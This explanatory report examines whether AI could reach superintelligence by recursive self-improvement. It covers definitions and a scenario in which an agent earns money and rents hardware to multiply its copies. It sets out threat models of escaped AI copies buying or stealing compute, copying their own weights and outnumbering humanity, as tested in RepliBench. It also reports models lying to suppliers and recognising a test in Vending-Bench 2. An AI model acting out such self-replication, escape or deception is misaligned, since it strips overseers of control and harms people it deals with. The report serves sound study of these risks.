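# Could software become much smarter than humans by improving itself? The argument and the missing existence proof

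## What is being claimed, and what would count as an existence proof?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better system, which helps produce a still better one, and so on. Some researchers expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Others doubt that the process can go that far, or that it can run at all without people. As of December 2026, nobody has shown a system doing this without human help.

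The best-known form of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

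This argument starts from a machine that already outdoes every human. Good thought that designing one would require a better understanding of the brain, and spent most of the paper on a theory of how the brain handles memory and meaning, but gave no design for the machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that if engineers could build one, spending twice as much would probably produce ultraintelligence. The paper gives no calculation to support the factor of two. Good expected the best intellectual work in the meantime to come from people and machines working closely together. He put the chance of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century at better than even,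 but none was built. His guess that the machine would use a very large artificial neural network looks better, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it in writings of 2001 and 2008, and think he may have coined it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky meant self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its skill at some task. A chess program that plays better every day would not qualify unless it was also getting better at redesigning itself.

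### How people build and improve AI models

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. In training, a company feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. The finished weights are stored in a file. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model, which means computing its output for a given input. They can run as many copies at once as the hardware allows.

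All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train models, run them and test research ideas. An agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. It can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Much of AI research is work like this, which is why people think an AI system could do it.

A developer can get a more capable model by using more compute for training, or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures the second kind of progress. It rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better methods had cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, a halving about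 every nine months. Because such gains need no new machines, software could in principle keep improving on a fixed stock of hardware. It is harder to say whether it could do so for long, partly because researchers need a good deal of compute to find better methods.

### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about self-improving AI often slide between four claims:

1. Software much smarter than humans is possible.
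2. AI could do the research that leads to it.
3. The process would feed itself, with each improvement helping to bring about the next.
4. All this could happen without human help.

It is easy to accept the first claim and reject the last. An engineer who designs computer chips, for example, may see the brain as a physical organ limited by the size of the skull and the speed of nerve signals, and see no reason why a machine could not outdo it. She also knows that every generation of AI so far has needed new chip factories and power supplies, and people to decide which experiments are worth running and notice when a good test score is misleading. She expects superintelligence to come, but with many thousands of people building it. A better argument that machines can outthink humans will not convince her that they can get there alone, because she already accepts that machines can outthink humans.

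One can argue that superhuman AI is coming without invoking self-improvement. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated the processing power of the human brain and when computer hardware would match it, and from this argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

Automated research also does not guarantee that progress will speed up. AI could take over all the research, and progress might still slow down if each new idea were harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good's "unquestionably". Progress can also speed up while humans remain involved. In one of the futures described in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, efficiency gains keep compounding while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. *From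 AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from human-level ability to superintelligence, says autonomy would make an explosive transition more likely but does not treat it as a requirement.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

In the first week of June 2026, two leading AI companies used different definitions of recursive self-improvement when reporting whether it had begun. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) described "early signs" of it in today's systems, meaning that AI is speeding up AI development. Two days later Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet", referring to a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. At both companies, agents were doing a growing share of the coding while people set the research goals, which meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

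The phrase has been used in different senses even in discussing a single company, Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reporting on Anthropic's research agenda a month earlier, had applied it to AI that merely helps speed up AI research. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more and more productive. The economist Tom Cunningham includes both in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which collects terms from about thirty publications.

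Researchers outside the companies are similarly divided. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, because developers use one generation of models to help write the code for the next (Fortune, *What is recursive self-improvement?*, 2026). A researcher named Yang, interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), does not consider today's practice genuine recursive self-improvement. In Yang's view, a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself. At present, people decide which part of the code the AI should improve and have to check the results.

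Cunningham and colleagues avoid the quarrel by defining four narrower terms. The last column below spells out what each definition does not settle.

| Term | Definition in Cunningham and colleagues | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow | Whether progress speeds up. Most technologies arguably have such loops, and AI has had them for a long time |
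| R&D automatability | AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether companies actually replace their researchers, and whether progress speeds up |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are sufficient to make progress accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute | Whether people still take part, and how long the acceleration lasts |
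| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | What would stop the real process before that |

The third row requires human labour to stop growing, but not to disappear. A laboratory with a constant staff of a thousand researchers could meet this condition, and full automation would not guarantee that a laboratory met it.

"Intelligence explosion" has a strict mathematical sense in the table, but most writers use it more loosely to mean a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity; a model that predicts one is useful only until it breaks down. Ord deliberately defines recursive self-improvement broadly, to cover everything from cases where humans do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of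 it, including gains that quickly fizzle out.

Some definitions depend less on who does the work than on whether the method of improvement itself gets better. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires a recursively self-improving system to get "better at getting better". Engineering a faster type of memory would count, but buying more memory would not, because the system would be no better at improving itself afterwards. Good was less strict, and wrote of a machine that could improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. The difference matters in scenarios where an AI agent earns money and rents more hardware. By Yampolskiy's definition, the agent is only growing until it uses that hardware to find a better design.

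*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) turns the same idea into a test for particular programs. A system passes if a change it keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Many systems that search for better programs or agent designs fail because their rules for proposing and judging changes stay largely fixed, and the survey classes them as precursors. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which covers 45 systems, likewise found that the part that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program.

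An even stricter condition is that the gains outpace the rising difficulty of further progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold at the point where a small gain in AI research ability produces enough extra research productivity to outweigh that difficulty. This point is not tied to a particular level of intelligence. The paper expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, the quantity that epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow or die out.

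Defining the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is less of a practical problem than measurement. *From AGI to ASI* uses "self" to mean only that the process refers back to itself, and Ord counts a system that builds an entirely new successor as well as one that edits its own files. In comments on OpenAI's policy proposals, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that metrics for recursive self-improvement do not yet exist. Without them, two people who agreed on a definition could disagree about whether a given laboratory had met it.

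### What would count as an existence proof

In mathematics, an existence proof establishes that something with certain properties exists, often by producing an example. Outside mathematics, people use the term for a single real instance that shows something is possible. Roger Bannister showed that a human could run a mile in under four minutes by doing it in 1954. His run did not show how many others could do it, and the lack of an earlier example had not shown that it was impossible. Here, an existence proof would be a system that improves itself repeatedly and ends up far above human ability.

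People on different sides of the debate cite different evidence, most often the human brain. The brain shows that general intelligence can exist in a physical object, but it is not an example of intelligence far above the human level. It also does not redesign itself. People have accumulated knowledge and tools for millennia with brains much like those of their distant ancestors.

AI-assisted AI research comes closer, because its products feed back into the research. Yampolskiy calls improvement by human scientists and AI programs together "indirect" recursive improvement, and calls it "direct" only when a system makes all the modifications itself. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. The laboratories now have a much stronger form of indirect improvement, which demonstrates partial feedback but not what would happen without the human researchers.

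An existence proof would be a chain of AI systems in which each builds a more capable successor without human help. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked a commercial AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. One prompt with no real detail was enough. When asked to improve the result, the system tried a range of changes with some apparent success. The new model was still far weaker than the system that made it, which is unsurprising given how little compute an ordinary user gets. AI systems can already make a model with almost no human help, and laboratories can make better models with a great deal of machine help, but nobody has yet shown an AI system producing a significantly more capable successor on its own.

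Even that would be only one link in the chain that Good's argument needs, as Ord reads it. Each system must build the next, and each must be better at AI research than its maker. If a system built a better successor, but the successor could not do the same, that would disprove the claim that machines cannot improve on themselves. It would provide little evidence about whether they can go far beyond humans.

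It also matters how much human help is allowed. Conitzer took part in a working group in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead, and its members soon found that they had to define the term. Does it count if people still carry out a few of the steps? What if the AI does all the work, but people approve each stage or keep supplying the hardware? The researcher Ajeya Cotra has proposed a usable lower bar called "adequacy", which Cunningham includes in his collection. It is the first point at which machines can keep some output going in a field, even with great difficulty, with no humans involved. For AI research, that would rule out having a person pick the experiments or repair a failed training run. It would also seem to rule out having a person pay for the computers, unless the system can find the money itself.

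## How could an AI agent get from earning money to greater intelligence?

An AI system with no human backer would have to pay for its own computers. According to the bootstrapping argument, a capable enough agent could do so by selling its work, and the money would eventually make it more intelligent. The agent earns more than it costs to run and spends the surplus renting hardware to run more copies of itself. Some copies keep earning while others do AI research. When they have enough money and good enough ideas, they train a better system, which repeats the cycle from a stronger position.

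Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) described an AI that quickly becomes far more intelligent by rewriting its own software or by "buying (or stealing)" access to much more hardware. Yudkowsky expected it to spread onto existing machines, because waiting for new chip factories would be too slow. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the rate at which intelligence rises equals the effort going into improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Extra copies of the AI add to the effort. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the book, the process becomes self-reinforcing after a "crossover" point, when much of the effort comes from the AI.

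In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that human-level AIs could do paid work and use the income to buy or rent hardware. Running more copies on that hardware might quickly bring their numbers into the billions. They would not need bodies to rent a server, since they could work through human allies or pose as ordinary customers. The bootstrapping argument also requires the AIs to become more intelligent, but Karnofsky's does not, because he wanted to show that AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it.

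Each step rests on an assumption of its own.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The agent earns more than it costs to run | Customers will pay more for its work than they would pay to run a comparable model themselves |
| It pays for hardware | It can hold money, suitable machines are available, and somebody will rent them to it |
| It runs more copies | It has its own weights, or can keep buying access from the company that has them |
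| The copies earn money and do research | There is enough paid work to go round, and the research can make do with the compute left over |
| They produce a better system | Their ideas work, and they can afford the training |
| The better system repeats the cycle | The improvement is big enough to put the next one within reach |

An agent that makes a profit from freelance programming has completed only the first of the six steps in the table. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the whole pathway. If each step had an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones had worked, the agent would have about a 26% chance of completing all six. It might also bypass some steps, for instance by stealing hardware.

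### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose, for illustration, that one copy of an AI agent costs $4 an hour to run and earns $6 an hour, day and night. Over a 730-hour month, it costs $2,920 and earns $4,380. If someone provides the first $2,920 and the agent spends all its income on the next month's hardware, it can run 1.5 times as many copies each month. After 17 months, it can run 1.5 to the power 17, or about 1,000 copies.

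Running 1,000 copies would cost about $35 million a year, which is a lot for a freelancer but very little by the standards of the AI industry. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts investment in chip production already in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and $35 million is less than 0.02% of even $200 billion. At the same rate of growth, though, the agent would have a million copies after 34 months, and spending $35 billion a year to run them would make it very easy to notice.

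80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, uses a much wider margin in its example. A chip that costs about $2 an hour but can do the work of a human professional might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. At $20, an agent could multiply its copies tenfold every month and reach 1,000 copies in three months.

Such a margin probably wouldn't last. Anyone else with an equally good model could rent the same hardware and charge a little less, and the agent's copies would also compete with each other for work. As long as $4 of computing produced $6 of work, more sellers would arrive, lowering the price of the work and raising the rent on the machines. Growth is very sensitive to the margin, as the table shows for a running cost of $4.

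| Earnings per copy, per hour | Growth per month | Copies after 17 months | Months to reach about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | 50% | 985 | 17 |
| $5.00 | 25% | 44 | 31 |
| $4.40 | 10% | 5 | 73 |
| $4.00 | none | 1 | never |

Even without rivals, the agent could flood its own market. If each doubling of the copies lowered the price of their work by 5%, earnings would fall from $6 to $4 at about 240 copies and growth would stop. But a few hundred extra workers would hardly affect the price in a market as large as programming, so competitors are the greater threat. *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a rough idea of how fast competitors multiply. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen about tenfold a year since 2022, and the hardware for running models has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these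 trends could support 25 times as many AIs each year as the year before. The agent would grow faster than that, about 130-fold in its first year, but only if its margin stayed at 50% despite the new competition.

An agent could protect its margin if it had something nobody else had, such as a better method. Yudkowsky considered two ways this might go. In one, AIs are similar enough to use each other's discoveries, and the inventor earns the most by selling to everyone, so all the AIs improve together and none gets far ahead. In the other, designs differ too much for discoveries to transfer easily, and the leading project keeps its methods secret and gets far ahead. Yudkowsky leaned towards the second but didn't rule out the first. If the agent sells its best idea, it raises money for hardware but gives away the advantage that was earning the money.

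Research costs money too, because a copy doing research has no customer. Suppose the agent puts a third of its copies on research. The other two-thirds earn $6 an hour each, an average of $4 an hour across all the copies. Each copy also costs $4 an hour, so there is no money left for growth. With these numbers, the agent can grow 50% a month and do no research, put a third of its copies on research and not grow, or do something in between.

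### More copies, or a smarter system?

The weakest step is the one from more hardware to more intelligence. A thousand copies of a model start out with no more knowledge than a single copy. The agent could spend its computing budget in four ways, each with different effects.

Running more copies lets the agent do many things at once, which helps when a job can be divided into parts, or when the agent can make many attempts and easily recognise a good one. Bostrom called a system that excels in this way a "collective superintelligence". According to *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, such a system can improve by adding members or by organising them better.

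Yudkowsky illustrates the limits with a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played a "World Team" over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest individual members could have, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. The game is imperfect evidence because Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions, and because human players cannot copy a grandmaster's skill into one another. Copies of a model all have the same skill from the start, so they should waste less effort than the World Team did, though they would also tend to share the same blind spots.

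A second option is to run each copy faster. How much that helps depends on what limits the work. Yudkowsky remarked that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time, whereas mathematicians are limited by little except thought. AI research is somewhere in between, because researchers have to wait for experiments that use scarce compute. Renting more machines doesn't always make a copy run faster, either. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that chips had barely become faster at doing one step after another since 2004.

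The agent can also let each copy reason for longer. A model that writes out intermediate steps can try several approaches and catch some of its mistakes before it answers, so it may solve problems that it could not solve when it answered quickly. But its weights stay the same, so it will be no better at the next problem unless it has kept useful notes or somebody trains it on the results.

Training a better model changes what every copy can do from the outset. If the change is large enough, it produces what Bostrom called a "quality superintelligence", able to do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The chain depends on this kind of improvement. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, pointed out in a podcast interview (*Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*) that extra compute can be used to train larger AIs as well as to run more copies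 of the existing one, and that doing both brings a greater gain than a second copy would. But training is expensive, and the cost multiplies with each improvement.

### What scaling laws imply

A scaling law is a measured relationship between the resources used to train a model and how well the model performs. For language models, the error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to C to the power −b, where C is the training compute and b is a small number. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put b at about 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. With that value, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%. Each further 11% cut needs another tenfold increase, so two cuts take 100 times the original compute.

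Cuts in error of about 11% have accompanied large gains in what models can do, and customers have paid for those gains. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading AI companies have been increasing their compute three- to fourfold each year while their revenue has grown four- to fivefold. This suggests that revenue from one round of hardware could help fund the next. It doesn't show that hardware alone caused the revenue growth, because the companies also found better methods and more customers over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress in methods has depended on growth in compute, which shortages of power and capital could slow.

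*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives a simple model in which an AI can, at each moment, either make money to buy hardware or work on its own algorithms. Its intelligence is I = ln(S × H), where S is the quality of its software, H is its hardware and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the hardware adds about 0.69 to I, whether the AI goes from one machine to two or from 1,000 to 2,000. If its hardware grows by 50% a month, I rises by about 0.41 every month, so exponential growth in money and machines produces only linear growth in intelligence.

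Nobody knows what 0.41 units of intelligence would mean in practice, and the logarithm is an assumption. Still, the model shows why income alone is not enough for the bootstrapping argument. For intelligence to rise faster and faster, the research also has to improve S quickly.

Yudkowsky described a more pessimistic version, in which an AI puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gets a return of log(w), which it adds to its next effort. If w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908 and the second is 6.915, and the AI soon gains almost nothing more by reinvesting. Yudkowsky doubted that intelligence works like this, partly because human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each substantial advance. However, it is unclear how far this evidence about brains and natural selection applies to training runs.

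The cost of training is a particular problem for an agent that starts with little money. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that a human-level system would take 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 calculations a second to run. He used these guesses about a future system to show how many copies a developer could run after training one. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, so the same amount of computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

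By the same ratio, the agent with 1,000 copies would need more than 300,000 years to train an equal of itself from scratch, even if it stopped all other work and used their hardware for training. It could greatly reduce that time by training existing weights further or by finding much more efficient methods. Without such a shortcut, it could become a sizeable business and still be far from able to build its successor.

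### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Large numbers of copies can still produce results that a single copy might never reach. The clearest example so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

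OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff ran an unreleased model as groups of agents that could exchange messages and run code. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. On this problem alone, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Another OpenAI model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

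If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of work between them. A single agent at the same speed might have needed less time than that to get the same result, because groups duplicate effort. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a single agent given the same total budget, so it is uncertain how much the number of agents contributed.

Several other things changed along the way. Nearly 100 agents had already spent about 50 hours solving a related problem on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents and moved agents over from other problems. They used the company's coding agent, Codex, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The agents also built on human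 mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, in which an infinite series of well-behaved solutions combines into one that blows up.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to large numbers of attempts. If 9,999 fail and one produces a valid proof, the effort has succeeded, and Lean can identify the valid proof. A proposed way of training better models is harder to check, because somebody has to train a model with it, usually more than once, and an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. Ten thousand agents could suggest far more ideas than they had the compute to test.

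OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the Navier–Stokes problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens from all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. A total of $3 million to $7 million for 880,000 agent-hours works out to between $3 and $8 an hour, so the $4 in the earlier example is at least the right order of magnitude.

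OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the $1 million prize. An agent living on its earnings would have lost a lot of money on one of the most celebrated results in mathematics. The proof also did not make the agents smarter. They received an improved model partway through, but it came from a training run that OpenAI had begun in August and was paying for separately.

### When a laboratory pays

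Most people who take recursive self-improvement seriously expect it to happen inside an AI company, where the money and hardware are already in place. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on the expected size of computing clusters in about 2027. The agent in the example, by contrast, needs almost three years of uninterrupted 50% monthly growth to reach its first million.

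Some earlier writers expected the number of AIs to jump suddenly for a different reason. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) described a "computing overhang": if the software for human-level AI proved very hard to find, computers might be cheap and plentiful by the time it was found, and copies of the first such AI could spread across them until they outnumbered people. A member of the reading group on Bostrom's book doubted this, asking in *Superintelligence 6* why developers would have left so much useful hardware idle on the way to human-level AI. Another member granted that an AI able to earn or steal money could transform a project run by nine people in a basement, but thought the money would make little difference to a government-funded Manhattan Project. The leading AI companies are now much closer to the Manhattan Project, and they have been buying hardware as fast as they can.

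AI companies also have their own version of the loop from earnings to hardware. They sell the use of their models, buy more chips with the revenue, and use the chips to train and run better models. 80,000 Hours considers this loop better supported by evidence than the one in which AI improves its own algorithms. The hardware loop would end when an extra chip earned less than it cost, perhaps because customers already had all the machine intelligence they could use. It shows that better models can bring in money for more compute, but it isn't an example of an AI supporting itself, because people currently run it and investors cover the losses.

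Many objections to the bootstrapping argument apply only to the lone agent. It may fail to make a profit or obtain its own weights. A hosting company may ask for proof of identity, and the authorities may notice the agent and shut it down. Copies that a laboratory runs on its own machines with its own money face none of these problems. If agents could not pass identity checks, that would be no reason to doubt that a million of them could find a better way to train a model.

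Other objections apply to both routes. According to scaling laws, each step of improvement costs more than the last, whoever pays. Copies working in parallel still have to share what they find, and someone or something has to tell good ideas from bad ones. These problems remain even for the laboratory, which can spend far more on them.

A lone agent would have its best chance in a world that had been cautious with AI. Karnofsky considers a scenario in which people deliberately limit human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers. Shulman calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped copy could rent some of the idle machines, earn money with them, and grow rapidly with hardly any competitors. Today, companies already compete for hardware and sell the work of their own models, so an escaped copy would have to outbid them for machines and undercut their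 prices.

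## How much of that route have AI agents completed?

AI agents have made money in simulated businesses, started copies of models on rented machines in tests, and finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person more than a day. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities one at a time, with people supplying what the agent would have needed from the previous step. Based on the published evidence, no agent has yet paid for its hardware with its own earnings or used that hardware to build a better system.

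### Running a business

The best-known test of whether a model can make money is Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, both simulated and real. In the first version, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model broke down in some runs. The model would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then enter what Steel.dev, which keeps a directory of agent benchmarks, calls "meltdown" loops, and it rarely recovered. The breakdowns did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a bigger memory probably would not have prevented them.

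Real shops went badly too. In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes and chat with customers. Anthropic reported that it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they had cost. At a larger kiosk in a newspaper's offices, one agent ran the business and another acted as chief executive. Futurism reported that the business started with $1,000 and was ruined by spending it on things like a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Office workers who know that a machine is in charge are probably not typical customers, but a business has to be able to handle unusual customers too.

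By August 2025, AI agents were running seven real vending machines for Andon Labs. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported total sales of more than $14,000 and noted that these were not profits. Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast episode with the company's founders, covers more ambitious later ventures, including a shop with a lease and human staff, run by an agent called Luna, and a café in Sweden. Managing a lease and a payroll takes more ability than restocking a machine, but it doesn't show that an agent can cover its costs, especially if those include the model itself and the time of the people who set up the business.

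The best evidence on profits still comes from simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email and pays a $2 daily fee. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens.

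The company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) also lists the fees for using several of the models. The last column below subtracts those fees and the $500 starting money.

| Model | Average final balance | Fees for using the model | Gain after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

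In the simulation, GPT-6 Sol made about $134 for every dollar it cost to run. Agents have also improved quickly. Grok 4.3 finished with $35, while Grok 4.7, a later model in the same series, finished with $10,537. If the simulation is anything like a real business, the newest agents could easily earn more than they cost to run.

This does not mean they could multiply. In the earlier calculation, each new copy earned as much as the last because it sold its own labour. But a second copy of GPT-6 Sol would add very little to the income from a single vending machine, because one copy can already manage it. To double its income, the agent would need another machine in another good location, with its own customers.

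Competition also cuts the profits, as critics of the bootstrapping argument would expect. When Andon Labs had only three sellers, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, run machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol's average balance fell 27%, from $14,428 to $10,530. Grok 4.7's fell 25% and Opus 5.5's fell 12%.

Some of the money came from behaviour that would be risky outside a simulation, where a supplier might check a claim or sue. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. Dishonesty does not seem necessary for a high score, though, since Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, which made the most money, never lied.

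In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relayed Andon Labs' explanation that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore understate what it could do in a real business. Conversely, a model that recognises the simulation might score highly partly because it has read about how simulated customers behave.

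### Paid freelance work

An agent with no physical premises would be more likely to sell its labour online. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on such work, using 240 real freelance projects, from architecture and animation to data analysis. According to *Remote Labor Index*, a description of the benchmark by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, the original work totalled more than 6,000 hours and $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 a project. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

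*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent completed 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the best rate was 15.8%, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved that rate, while its Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Part of the rise came from better tools around the models. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts.

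If a client paid only for acceptable work, and the acceptable projects were of average value, Fable 5's 15.8% success rate would earn it about $92 per attempt. The testers allowed it to spend up to $150 per project, so attempts that came close to that limit would lose money on average. Not all of them did, and in practice an agent could stick to the kinds of work it does well. A few of these might be quite profitable even though the average project is not.

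To stick to what it does well, the agent has to know when its work is good enough, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their own output. It also built an automated judge, which rated GPT-5.5's work acceptable on 17.9% of projects, while human judges had accepted about 6%. In one case GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom alongside an attractive picture from an image generator, and the difference is visible only when one opens the 3D file. An agent that relied on such a judge would send clients a lot of unacceptable work.

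The benchmark also leaves out much of what a freelancer does. The agent receives a brief and all the files, so it does not have to find the client, agree a price or chase an unpaid bill. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even high scores on tests of this kind would not imply that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. Nobody seems to have published Remote Labor Index scores for the models released since Fable 5. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, late 2026) reports a trial of six models on tasks that Epoch AI staff really do, in which none met the standard that the organisation expects of an employee.

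### Renting hardware and making copies

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the next two links in *RepliBench* (2025). *RepliBench* divided replication into four stages: obtaining money and other resources, copying a model's weights from where they are stored, starting the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. The institute tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups.

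The agents could rent machines from cloud providers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems. They struggled to pass some providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably for a long time. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, or 9 counting only the hardest versions of the tasks. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but were improving quickly.

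For those scores, the models had ten tries at each task, which is generous. If the tries are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each one will succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time. A company that checks identities may not let a suspicious customer try ten times.

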